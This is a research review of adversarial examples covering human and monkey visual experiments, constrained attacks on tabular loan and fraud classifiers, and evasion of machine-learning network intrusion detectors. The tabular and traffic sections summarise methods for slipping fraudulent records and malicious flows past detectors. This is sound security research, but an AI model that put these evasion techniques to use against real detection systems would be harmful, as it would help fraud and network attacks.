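Veerabadran and colleagues then tested smaller perturbations, limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. Each of their three main experiments had almost 400 participants, who could look at two versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked.

In one experiment, the researchers perturbed two versions of an image, each towards a different wrong class. For example, they showed two pictures of an omelette and asked which looked more like a cat. In other trials, they asked about the second class. Differences in image quality cannot explain the results, because the right answer for the same pair depended on which class they asked about.

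At a budget of 2/255, people chose the version that the attack favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Averaged over all four budgets, people chose it about 55% to 57% of the time. The perturbations influenced close comparisons, but people made few mistakes when classifying single perturbed pictures, even at 16/255.

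Perturbations from convolutional networks and from transformers both influenced people. In a direct comparison, people found the transformers' versions more like the intended class. The transformers' perturbations tended to follow edges in the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that people and networks both respond to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

In experiments with more conspicuous images, how often people agree with the network depends heavily on how the test is designed. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) concluded that people can anticipate how a network will label many kinds of adversarial image, including ones that look like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that this agreement fell almost to chance when they controlled for the choice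 of images and the answers on offer. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour.

### Perturbations made on robust networks

Perturbations from adversarially trained networks have much larger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, recruited 119 people online, showed them animal pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine classes. The main comparison used perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 30. A perturbation of that size, spread over an image's 150,528 colour values, typically changes each value by about 20 steps out of 255. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 does not stop people from recognising the object.

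| Perturbation at l2 budget 30 | Effect on people |
|---|---|
| from an ordinary ResNet-50 | almost none |
| from a robust ResNet-50, towards any wrong class | about 90% no longer gave the original class |
| from a robust ResNet-50, towards a chosen class | about 60% gave the chosen class (chance: 11%) |

The result for the ordinary network does not contradict Elsayed and colleagues' finding. They attacked ten networks at once, which probably removes patterns specific to any one of them, and their participants chose between only two answers.

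It is less clear that the robust network's perturbations fooled anyone, because a budget of 30 is large enough to change what a picture shows. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* that an l2 budget above 20 allows an attacker to fool people simply by pasting in an object of another class. In Gaziv and colleagues' follow-up tests, viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds gave much the same results, so brief viewing does not explain people's new answers. Some of these pictures may therefore no longer fit their labels, like some of the attacked CIFAR-10 images.

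Smaller changes had some effect too. People's chance of choosing the intended class passed 10% at a budget of about 9, or 6 steps out of 255 per colour value. The ordinary network's perturbations never raised it that high, even at a budget of 30. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as to disrupt a second robust network by the same amount. This comparison favoured people, because the attack had been designed on a network of the same family as the second one.

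### Neurons that respond to invisible changes

Guo and colleagues came closer to attacking a brain directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects. Each site picks up the activity of a few neurons.

1. Fit a robust network to predict how the sites respond to images.
2. Use PGD on this model to design perturbations that should change each site's response as much as possible.
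3. Show the monkey the original and perturbed images, and record the responses.
4. Refit the model to the new recordings, and repeat over six days.

They measured each change in response relative to the site's normal variation between images. With the same l2 budgets, units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons. Units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons.

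The neurons' true sensitivity must be at least as high as measured, because the attack relied on an imperfect model. As the model improved between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest perturbations, with an l2 size of 1, grew 2.7-fold. When people were asked whether two images were identical, they detected these perturbations only 51% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. A perturbation of size 2.5 could make a site respond as strongly to a picture from the class it responded to least as to one from the class it responded to most.

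Sensitive neurons do not necessarily make perception fragile. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of attack in three macaques. One site fired 54 to 294 times a second in response to ordinary images. Perturbations that were almost invisible to people raised its average to 514, while the other recorded sites changed little. The researchers suggest that many different states of these neurons may produce the same perception. The area contains about 10 million neurons, so a disturbance in a few of them could have no effect on later stages. Neither study tested what the monkeys perceived.

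These attacks also depend on choosing a good model of the brain. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, fitted many networks to human brain scans. The fitted models predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well, but tiny perturbations drastically changed the predictions of most of them. Perturbations made on one ordinary model often failed on the others. If a perturbation designed on such a model has no effect on a person, the model may be inaccurate, and a different perturbation may still affect that person.

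### Images on which robust networks disagree

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robust networks agree with people on unfamiliar images, as they should if adversarial training made networks see as people do. The study used controversial stimuli, which are images designed to make two models disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced this method in *Controversial stimuli* (2019). A person's answer can match at most one of the two models, so it always counts against at least one.

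Reznik and colleagues took four robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers. For each pair, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two networks confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". The search used only the networks' output probabilities. It produced 1,008 images, three for every combination of network pair and assigned classes. Sixty people each judged 168 images, choosing between the two classes with no time limit. Every image received ten judgements.

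| Prediction from | Images | Individual choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| each of the four networks | built to set it against another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| each of the four networks | built using two of the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| each of 17 other robust networks | all | 60.7% to 73.2% |
| the majority of the other nine people | built to set each network against another | 85.0% to 86.8% |

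The average over the four networks in the first row had to be 50%, because the two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers and each human choice therefore agreed with exactly one of them. An individual network could still have scored much higher. In simulations where people shared one network's view of the classes, that network predicted 85.5% to 87.9% of their choices. In the actual experiment, people did not favor any of the four networks' answers, even on images where all ten people agreed. On those images, the networks scored between 45.3% and 54.5%.

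The 17 other networks allow a fairer comparison, because nobody had designed the images to expose their flaws. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, networks that resisted attacks better did not agree with people significantly more often.

The images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense of small changes to photographs with known classes. Adversarial training does not directly constrain a network's outputs outside the perturbation budget. The results therefore show a limit on what networks learn from this training, but do not contradict their measured robust accuracy.

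People also had an advantage, because nobody searched for images that one person would classify differently from everyone else. Each search that was run could try up to 11,000 candidate images and received exact probabilities from the models for each one. At the participants' pace of about six seconds per image, one person would need about 18 hours to guide a search of that length, and would give only a choice and a rough confidence level for each image. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may also have hidden weaknesses.

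### What human resistance says about the causes

No one has tested human robustness with a white-box attack. Networks can also look safe when tested only with perturbations transferred from other models, as the early experiments on MNIST showed.

The experiments therefore cannot refute the theorems that every classifier must be fragile in high dimensions. If photographs met the theorems' assumptions, people would have adversarial examples too, though not necessarily the ones that fool networks. But this limit would apply equally to every classifier, so it cannot explain why the same perturbation of 2/255 swayed an unfamiliar network so much more than it swayed people. That difference must come from what each has learned or how each processes an image.

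The results better fit the view that networks rely on fragile patterns in the data. If those patterns carry real information about the class, people might pick up a little of it, as they did in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments. The effect was small, which suggests that people give these patterns little weight and that accurate vision does not require relying on them heavily. Perturbations made with robust networks affect people much more, as we would expect if adversarial training pushes networks towards patterns that people also use. Reznik and colleagues' results show that the match between robust networks and people is still far from complete.

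Human experiments provide less evidence about why networks learn to rely on fragile patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that richer experience, a wider range of tasks, knowledge of three-dimensional structure and feedback connections may make people more resistant. Networks given some of these advantages have become more robust, but nobody has shown which advantage matters most in people.

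A stronger test of human robustness is possible without gradients. Guo and colleagues proposed adapting their experiment to perception. Researchers would fit a model to people's answers, attack the model, show people the resulting adversarial examples and refit the model. If human errors kept rising with each round while the perturbations stayed small, the apparent robustness of human vision would be partly due to weak attacks.

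## Small perturbations of tabular data

People can look at a perturbed photograph and say whether it still shows a dog, but they can't check a row of a table this way. If a loan application gives an income of $51,000 instead of $50,000, nobody can tell by looking whether the difference is negligible or changes how likely the applicant is to repay.

Tables differ from images in other ways that matter to an attacker:

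- Features have different units, such as dollars, months and counts, so a single limit on raw values makes no sense.
- Some features are categories, such as the purpose of a loan. Networks usually read them through one-hot encoding, which gives each option its own column, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. An ordinary gradient step can turn this into a loan that is 0.9 for a car and 0.1 for a wedding.
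- Some features are out of the attacker's reach. A borrower can ask for a smaller loan but cannot edit a credit bureau's records.
- Rules link features to one another. For example, nobody can have more open accounts than accounts in total. Researchers call such a rule a domain constraint.

Attacks designed for images don't account for any of this. In an extreme example from *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), the black-box attack HopSkipJump wrote values as high as 247,739 into a column meant for category codes. Even *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studies large pretrained models for tables, lets the attacker change every feature.

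### What counts as a small change

The usual approach is to rescale every feature, often to the range 0 to 1, and then apply a norm. This solves the problem of units but makes any change of category count as large. Switching a one-hot encoded category changes one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, an l2 distance of 1.41. An l2 budget of 0.5, a common choice for tables, would therefore rule out every switch, even if the attacker only has to tick a different box on a form.

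The l0 norm counts the changed features, which is closer to the number of separate things an attacker must do, but it doesn't limit how far each feature moves. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) limit the change in each numerical feature to a fixed fraction of its range, and then try to change as few features as possible.

Another option is to measure a perturbation by how much money it costs the attacker. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe a method by Kireev and colleagues that sets a price for changing each feature and limits the total. This is the most realistic measure for fraud, but somebody has to work out the prices by hand for every new dataset.

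He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, focus more on whether a change would stand out. Besides the distance moved and the number of features changed, they measure how large each change is relative to the feature's normal variation. They also check whether the new row is an outlier, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features. By this measure, a large loan with a tiny instalment can be an outlier even if both numbers are ordinary on their own.

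### A loan and its instalment

The monthly instalment on a loan depends on the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the term of T months:

instalment = L × r × (1 + r)ᵀ / ((1 + r)ᵀ − 1)

For a loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, the monthly instalment is $332.14. Suppose a model rejects an application if the instalment plus 1% of the loan amount exceeds $420. Here the total is $432.14, so the model rejects the application.

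An attacker may change the amount by up to $500 and the instalment by up to $50. An unconstrained attack lowers both by the maximum, to $9,500 and $282.14. The total drops to $377.14 and the model accepts the application. But a loan of $9,500 on these terms has an instalment of $315.54, so the record is impossible, and a simple check would catch the $33.40 difference.

There are three common ways to make an attack respect the rule:

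- **Penalty.** The attack subtracts a multiple of the $33.40 error from the loss it is trying to raise. It then looks for records that fool the model and nearly obey the rule, though the final record may still be slightly off.
- **Projection.** The attack moves to the nearest record that obeys the rule. If we measure distance after dividing amounts by 40,000 and instalments by 1,600, that record has an amount of about $9,090 and an instalment of $302. The amount has now moved by $910, so the attack must also check the budget again.
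- **Repair.** The attack keeps the new amount and overwrites the instalment with $315.54. The total is $410.54, and the model still accepts the application.

Repairing the record to obey the rule can also make the attack fail. If the model's limit were $405, it would accept the impossible record but reject the repaired one.

An attacker who knows the rule can do better by asking for 60 months instead of 36, which lowers the instalment on the full $10,000 to $222.44. But the longer term may also change how likely the borrower is to repay. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, assume that the true class stays the same within the perturbation budget. Some attacks counted as successful on tabular data may therefore be legitimate changes that should get a different answer.

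### Constrained Adaptive Attack

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) gives a general way to turn rules into penalties. A rule that a equals b becomes |a − b|, and a rule that a is at most b becomes max(0, a − b). If a record must obey several rules, the penalties are added together, and if it only has to obey one of two rules, the smaller penalty is used.

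They used the penalties in two attacks. C-PGD subtracts them from the loss that PGD raises. MoEvA2 is a genetic search that needs only the model's output probabilities. It starts with copies of the original record, which already obeys the rules, then repeatedly mixes and mutates them. It keeps the candidates that do best at fooling the model, staying close to the original and breaking few rules.

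They tested the attacks on two networks, one for loans from the company Lending Club and one that detects traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers). An adversarial example counted as a success only if it also obeyed every rule.

| Attack | Loans | Botnet traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, then a solver that restores the rules | 0% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 9.85% | 0% |
| MoEvA2 | 97.48% | 100% |

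Plain PGD fooled the botnet classifier on every record, but all the altered records broke at least one rule. After the solver changed these records to satisfy the rules, the classifier labeled all of them correctly again. C-PGD failed on this dataset because the penalties for the 360 rules linking its features pull each record in conflicting directions.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, improved the gradient method and combined it with the genetic search. Their attack, CAA, works as follows:

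1. Start once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.
2. Take a step that raises the loss minus the penalties, partly continuing in the direction of the previous step, and bring the record back within the budget.
3. Repair every feature that a rule defines by a formula, as with the instalment.
4. Shorten the steps when progress stalls, as AutoAttack does.
5. Run the genetic search on the records for which the gradient method found no valid adversarial example.

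The gradient part succeeded on 6,597 records where no earlier gradient attack had worked. Repair mattered most on the loan data, where several rules are formulas. Without repair, TabNet, one of the networks tested, kept 30.4% robust accuracy under the attack instead of 6.3%. Repair made almost no difference on two datasets with other kinds of rules.

The two parts of CAA complement each other. In the 2023 version of the work, the repaired records for one loan network obeyed every formula, while only 32% of the genetic search's results satisfied one of the formulas and only 8% satisfied another. On botnet traffic, only the genetic search found adversarial examples. In 19 of 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, CAA did at least as well as every other attack, and it took as little as a fifth of the time of the genetic search alone.

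### Learning the rules from data

CAA needs a person to write the rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues' CaFA learns them from the data, using a tool from database research that finds combinations of values that almost never occur together. CaFA allows up to 1% of the training data to break a rule, so a few faulty records don't stop it from finding a real one. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) also learns rules from data, but enforces them through penalties with adjustable weights.

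CaFA then attacks in three stages. The first, TabPGD, is a version of PGD with steps proportional to each feature's range. It rounds whole-number features, and for each categorical feature it adds up each option's gradients over all steps so far and picks the option with the largest total. The second stage freezes the feature that contributes least to the attack and runs TabPGD again. It repeats this until the attack stops working or reaches a set number of rounds. In the last stage, a solver changes as few features as it can to make the record obey the learned rules.

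When each numerical change was limited to a thirtieth of the feature's range, successful attacks altered 15% to 30% of the features on average. Limiting the number of changes also helped the altered records satisfy rules that were not built into the attack, because the unchanged features stayed consistent with each other.

The learned rules were far from perfect. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested them by breaking known rules in data from a bank's marketing campaign. A set of 5,000 learned rules caught 75.1% of the violations but also rejected 11.7% of genuine records. An older method produced 51,000 rules, which accepted 99.1% of genuine records but caught only 7.9% of the violations.

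### What the benchmarks found

TabAttackBench ran five attacks from image research on four kinds of model and 11 datasets, without any rules linking features. The attacks that limit the largest change to any feature were generally the most successful. On numerical data, the one-step fast gradient sign method often did about as well as PGD, unlike on robust image networks.

Such attacks were also easy to spot. They could move each feature by 30% of its range, which most people would not consider small, and nearly all the rows they produced from census data were outliers. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change, produced 14% to 34% outliers. Its rate was lower partly because it sometimes changed nothing and often did little better than random noise.

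The fast gradient sign method also changed almost none of the categories when attacking neural networks on data with many categories. PGD changed about half of the category columns, perhaps because it starts from a random point.

*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to test more than 200 models on five tasks, with rules enforced. It covered seven defences: adversarial training and six ways of adding artificial rows to the training data. The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of five neural-network designs for tabular data before and after adversarial training without artificial rows.

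| Network | Phishing addresses | Loans | Survival in intensive care | Botnet traffic | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9 → 56.7 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 45.9 → 65.1 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 94.0 → 95.0 |
| RLN | 10.8 → 56.2 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 60.9 → 66.6 | 94.1 → 97.1 | 94.0 → 96.0 |
| VIME | 49.5 → 69.8 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 50.3 → 52.1 | 40.8 → 94.0 | 95.0 → 92.0 |
| STG | 58.0 → 90.0 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 50.3 → 45.2 | 95.3 → 95.1 | 93.0 → 93.0 |
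| TabNet | 11.0 → 91.8 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 5.3 → 58.4 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 97.0 → 99.0 |

For the undefended STG network on intensive-care data, the CAA paper reports 63.8% instead of 50.3%, so adversarial training may have lowered this percentage by more than the table shows.

As with images, clean accuracy is a poor predictor of robustness. The five undefended loan networks all classified between 66% and 70% of the clean records correctly, yet their robust accuracy ranged from 0% to 53.6%. Adversarial training often made networks much more robust. In 16 of 20 combinations of task and architecture, at least one kind of artificial data made an adversarially trained network more robust. No kind was always best, but the simplest, which mixes the features of two real rows of the same class, was best most often.

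In the 2023 experiments, training on ordinary PGD examples, which need not satisfy the rules for valid records, was enough to protect most networks against attacks that do satisfy them. This defence takes much less computation because the trainer does not have to solve for valid records at every step.

The loss in clean accuracy is harder to judge than for images, because these tests cover only records from the class an attacker wants to escape, such as phishing addresses or loans that will default. A network that put every record in that class would score 100%, even though it would raise a false alarm on every other record. TabNet's clean accuracy on intensive-care data rose from 79.8% to 98.4% after adversarial training, which may mean only that it predicted death more often. On loans, its clean accuracy fell from 67.4% to 0%, so it classified none of the loans that would default correctly.

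Some of the high accuracies also reflect a short search. In the 2023 tests on botnet traffic, RLN kept 94.0% accuracy when the genetic search ran for 100 generations with 100 new candidates each. Doubling both numbers cut this to 1.0%. VIME fell from 40.8% to 1.3%, but TabTransformer stayed at 95.3%. Adversarially trained versions of all three stayed above 90%. The malware networks may also look robust partly because the search is too short for their 24,222 features.

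Simonetto and colleagues fooled undefended networks for phishing and loan data with adversarial examples made on other models, even without access to the original training data. The same approach failed on botnet traffic. When the attacker did not know the rules that valid data must follow, these transfer attacks failed on all three datasets.

### Do rules make models safer?

For a fixed perturbation budget, rules can only reduce an attacker's options, so a perfect attack would never do better with rules than without them. The dispute is about how much protection the rules give.

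*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) concluded that domain constraints, the rules that valid data must satisfy, make models much more robust to adversarial examples. Up to 82% of PGD's adversarial examples violated a constraint, and in one domain, changing the examples to satisfy the constraints restored 34% of the model's accuracy. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) had reached the opposite conclusion, because its attacks satisfied the constraints and still caused more than 95% misclassification. They succeeded about half the time when the attacker controlled only five randomly chosen features.

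The first result depends on an attack that applies the rules too late. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this on phishing data, using rules learned the same way as in the 2021 study. CaFA reached a success rate of 87.6% for valid examples, compared with at most 60% in that study. Even before the solver stage, 77.7% of CaFA's examples fooled the network and obeyed the rules, compared with 3.3% for a tuned version of PGD. Most of PGD's invalid records therefore came from how it handled the features, not from a scarcity of valid adversarial examples. However, the older kind of rule misses most violations, at least on the bank data, so satisfying those rules does not show that a record could exist.

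In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by holding the network, data and budget fixed and changing only how the attack handled the rules. They counted the records that changed the network's answer and obeyed every rule, and averaged the counts over three runs.

| How the attack treats the rules | Loans | Online payments | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
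| ignores them; a filter removes invalid records afterwards | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| repairs the record after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| repairs it, and leaves alone features the attacker cannot reach | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

For loans, the repair makes the instalment follow its formula. An attack that does this finds hundreds of times as many valid examples as filtering does, so filtering alone makes the network look almost perfectly safe when it isn't. The count in the last row is even higher because freezing the lender's data prevented violations of other rules. The total number of changed answers, valid or not, was about 2,830 with or without the freeze, so being unable to edit that data didn't make the borrower's attack less effective.

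The result for online payments was the opposite. Repairing the categories raised the count from 0 to 93.7, but freezing the features an attacker cannot change cut it to 4.3, so the network apparently relied mostly on those features.

The low count may be too optimistic, though, because a real fraudster could choose a different type of card, and the attack cannot switch any category. It can move each column by at most 0.1, which is too little to make a different column the largest. Its repair step then sets the largest column in each category to 1, which restores the original category.

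On this evidence, formulas and totals give a model little protection against an attacker who knows them. Features the attacker cannot change can protect it well if the model relies on them.

Adversarial training still helped when the attack followed the rules. Zeng and colleagues measured how well the loan network ranked risky loans above safe ones, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.20. The attack lowered the network's score from 0.308 to 0.105, but after adversarial training the network scored 0.316 under attack. They used the same ten-step attack for training and testing, so a longer or different search might lower the 0.316.

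Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues had tried to protect networks by adding a new feature for each of several pairs of features, equal to 1 if exactly one of the two was at or above its average. An attacker who changes the original features must then keep the new one consistent with them. This reduced the genetic search's success rate from 97.48% to 80.43% on loan data and from 100% to 0% on botnet traffic. But a formula defines each new feature, so CAA's repair step could fill it in automatically. The defence has not been tested against such an attack, so part of its benefit may come from hindering the genetic search in particular.

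A row can also obey every listed rule and still be impossible. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing websites and tried to edit their pages and addresses by hand to match the adversarial rows. This worked for about 55% of them with the best version of CaFA. Adding the learned rules worked no better than just changing as few features as possible, because the rules missed subtle links, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of hyperlink on a page.

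## Small perturbations of network traffic

The phishing experiment exposed a gap between the row of numbers a classifier receives and the web page that row describes. Researchers call the set of possible rows feature space, and the set of real objects they describe problem space. Attackers have to work in problem space. Against a network intrusion detection system (NIDS), which monitors traffic and flags attacks, they can only send packets, and each packet changes many features at once.

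### From packets to features

Computers exchange data in packets. A packet has a header with addresses and control information, and usually a payload, which is the data itself. Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) describe in *NetDiffuser* how a NIDS with a trained classifier processes them:

1. A collector copies passing packets and groups them into flows. A flow is the packets exchanged in one connection. They share a protocol, a pair of addresses and a pair of port numbers, which identify the programs at each end.
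2. An extractor turns each flow into a row of statistics. CICFlowMeter, a common extractor, computes around 80 of them, mostly sizes, counts, timings and rates.
3. A classifier reads the row and labels the flow normal or malicious.

Suppose a flow has five packets of 100, 100, 200, 600 and 1,000 bytes, sent half a second apart. Two seconds after the last one, the sender adds a packet of 40 bytes.

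| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| packets | 5 | 6 |
| total bytes | 2,000 | 2,040 |
| mean packet size | 400 | 340 |
| smallest packet | 100 | 40 |
| duration | 2 s | 4 s |
| mean gap between packets | 0.5 s | 0.8 s |
| longest gap | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| bytes per second | 1,000 | 510 |
| packets per second | 2.5 | 1.5 |

An attack borrowed from image research might lower a flow's recorded mean packet size from 400 bytes to 340 without changing its packet count of five or its total of 2,000 bytes. No flow can have all three values, because five packets with a mean of 340 bytes add up to 1,700 bytes.

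Some features also depend on things outside the flow. In NSL-KDD, a widely used collection of labelled connections, several features describe all the connections made in the previous two seconds. Round-trip times depend on the network and the computer at the other end.

### What a real attack has to satisfy

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues set out the general problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2020). With an image, an attacker who has worked out the new pixel values can simply save them. With software or traffic, there is usually no formula that leads from a row of features back to an object. Many objects can share one row, and some rows have no object at all. The attacker has to change the object itself and see what happens to the features. A successful attack must meet four conditions:

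- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain changes. Someone who controls one end of a connection can't rewrite the replies from the other end.
- **Preserved function.** The altered object must still do its job. A flood of requests meant to overload a server must still overload it.
- **Plausibility.** The object must not look obviously odd to a person who inspects it.
- **Survival of preprocessing.** The changes must outlast any cleaning that happens before classification. A NIDS might discard malformed packets, for example.

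Pierazzi and colleagues also describe side-effect features, which change only because the attacker changed something else. If the sender in the example wanted only to lower the mean packet size, the other eight changes in the table are side effects, which may help the attack or undo it. The researchers tested their ideas on Android applications, not on traffic.

### Attacks on the features alone

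Many studies skip most of these conditions and change the row directly. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* enforced a few protocol rules learned from the training data, where a feature was allowed with a protocol if the two appeared together at least once. If the attack chose a service that runs only over TCP, one of the main protocols for carrying data, it also switched the flow to TCP and set all features not allowed with TCP to zero. The new row obeys the rules but describes a different connection.

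The study used NSL-KDD, whose 41 features become 123 after one-hot encoding, and UNSW-NB15, a newer dataset with nine classes of attack. Its main method changes the most influential features one at a time. In one run on NSL-KDD, this made a neural network classify at least 99% of the records in every attack class as normal, changing about four of the 123 features on average. The network was weak even before the records were altered, when it classified 2,532 of the 6,416 attack records (39%) as normal.

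A second method identified the features that the first changed most often, then applied the same few changes to every record. Changing three features this way sometimes fooled a network on more than 80% of test inputs. Both methods produced examples that transferred to models trained on separate data, including decision trees and other non-neural models. The highest transfer rates were 93% for the individually made examples and 100% for those made by applying the same changes to every record.

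The study did not check whether the altered attacks would still work, on the grounds that this would require a network much like the one the data came from. Instead, it included a test that randomly restricted which features the attacker could change. Success began to drop when the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 features. This is a weak substitute for checking the attacks themselves, because the features that make an attack work are not a random selection, and those the attacker is left free to change may include some that no real attacker can set.

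Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared different kinds of classifier on 1.2 million flows from a network of internet-connected devices. Their smallest l-infinity budget was a hundredth of each feature's standard deviation. At this budget, the accuracy of a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, fell by 73 percentage points from 99.98%, while a neural network kept 95.5%. They recommend the neural network where attackers may try to evade detection.

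The result is odd, though, because the perturbations were designed to fool the neural network, yet they barely affected it and severely degraded the forest. One possible reason is that the 30 features include each flow's identifier and timestamp, both converted to numbers. The forest may have learned when each attack took place, and shifting a timestamp by a hundredth of a standard deviation could move it past many other flows. If so, the 73-point change is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could alter real traffic.

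In *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who gets no feedback from the NIDS. This attacker trains a substitute model that combines neural networks with decision-tree models. Tree models have no gradient, so the attack estimates one by trying small random changes. It holds some features fixed, keeps the others within the range seen for that type of attack, and recalculates any feature computed from others.

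The attack succeeded about 70% of the time on average across the detectors tested, about 30 percentage points more than earlier methods. When the substitute was the same kind of model as the target, 1% of the training data was enough for the attack to succeed 90% to 96% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also set up a laboratory network of 12 servers and simulated four kinds of attack on it. Their attacker knew half of the features and 10% of the data.

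| Attack | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|
| botnet | 92% | 12% |
| password guessing | 95% | 5% |
| port scan | 97% | 13% |
| flooding | 98% | 16% |

Their method changes traffic features, not packets, and keeps the changes within limits meant to imitate what packets allow. They call this a test in a real environment. The original traffic did cross a real network, but they leave generating real adversarial traffic to other research.

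### Attacks that aim for valid flows

Three studies make the stronger claim that their adversarial flows could exist. Zolbayar, Weisman and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, trained one network to alter attack flows so that a detector accepts them, and a rival network to tell the altered flows from real ones. Kumar and colleagues used a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic data, and steered each flow towards being misclassified as the model removed the noise. You, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PLAA*, rebuilt flows packet by packet with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

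| Study | Data | What the attacker has | Success | Validity | Preserved function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zolbayar and colleagues | NSL-KDD, CICIDS-2017 | full access; up to 10,000 labelled flows; at most 740 | 99%; 85%; 70% | some features fixed, others kept in range | features tied to the attack type fixed |
| Kumar and colleagues | CICIDS-2017, CICDDoS2019, UNSW-NB15 | full access | 8% to 50%, after a filter | statistical similarity to real flows; a look at some examples | no separate test |
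| You and colleagues | CICIDS-2017, UNSW-NB15, NSL-KDD | the detector's class probabilities | 87% to 97% | statistics computed from packets | sizes, timings and rates compared with the original |

The checks used by Zolbayar and colleagues mostly treat features one by one, so they could accept the impossible row with five packets, 2,000 bytes and a mean size of 340, as long as each number was in its usual range. Even these loose rules about doubled the size of the perturbations the new attack needed to succeed 80% of the time. Under the same rules, the success rates of two older attacks fell from 100% to 0% and 19%, while the new attack succeeded 96% of the time.

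Success also depended on the dataset. With only 140 flows to learn from, the attacker fooled the detectors at least 90% of the time on CICIDS-2017, but 19% to 27% of the time on NSL-KDD. When the attacker could also send altered flows to the detector and learn from its outputs, success rose by up to 22 percentage points. Zolbayar and colleagues note that an attacker who does this on a live network risks discovery.

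Kumar and colleagues measured something different. They placed MANDA, a separate program that tries to spot and remove adversarial examples, in front of the classifier. They then counted success as the fraction of the original accuracy that was still missing after MANDA had done its work. On UNSW-NB15, a small network started with 89.1% accuracy:

| Attack | Accuracy without MANDA | Accuracy with MANDA |
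|---|---|---|
| fast gradient sign method | 16.4% | 62.2% |
| the same method with the diffusion model | 65.7% | 46.8% |

The diffusion model made the attack much weaker against the classifier alone but better at getting past the filter, so the attack succeeds more often only against systems that use such a filter.

To keep flows valid, they changed only 16 to 30 features that were weakly correlated with the rest. Weakly correlated features can still depend on others. Changing the smallest packet size, for example, can change the mean packet size, as they acknowledge. The altered flows resembled real traffic as a group, but this does not show that any particular flow could exist or that the attack it describes would still work.

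Building flows from packets, as You and colleagues did, avoids impossible statistics because each feature is computed from an actual list of packets. Their attack program can add to packets and change their timing, but it can't remove their original contents. It is rewarded when the detector rates the flow as more likely to be normal, and penalised when the flow's rate moves away from the original. According to the study, the attacker doesn't know which features the detector uses, yet the program reads those features at every step. It also reads the detector's class probabilities, which Zhang and colleagues consider impractical to obtain from a working NIDS.

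The study also gives a reason to doubt that the altered attacks still worked. A slow denial-of-service attack ties up a server by sending data at a very low rate. Padding the packets raised that rate, and in the flows that evaded detection it differed from the original by 33% to 63% on average, depending on the detector. Only an experiment on a server could show whether these flows still tie it up, and the study used stored datasets. None of the three studies sent its altered flows across a network.

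### How good a guide is feature space?

Success rates in feature space may overstate the danger, because many of the altered rows could never come from real packets. The drop from 100% to 0% or 19% for the two older attacks supports this, as does plain PGD's failure to produce valid botnet records in the previous section.

But in both cases, a different attack, which took the rules into account, succeeded almost every time. The invalid examples were useless to an attacker, but they correctly indicated that the classifier was easy to fool.

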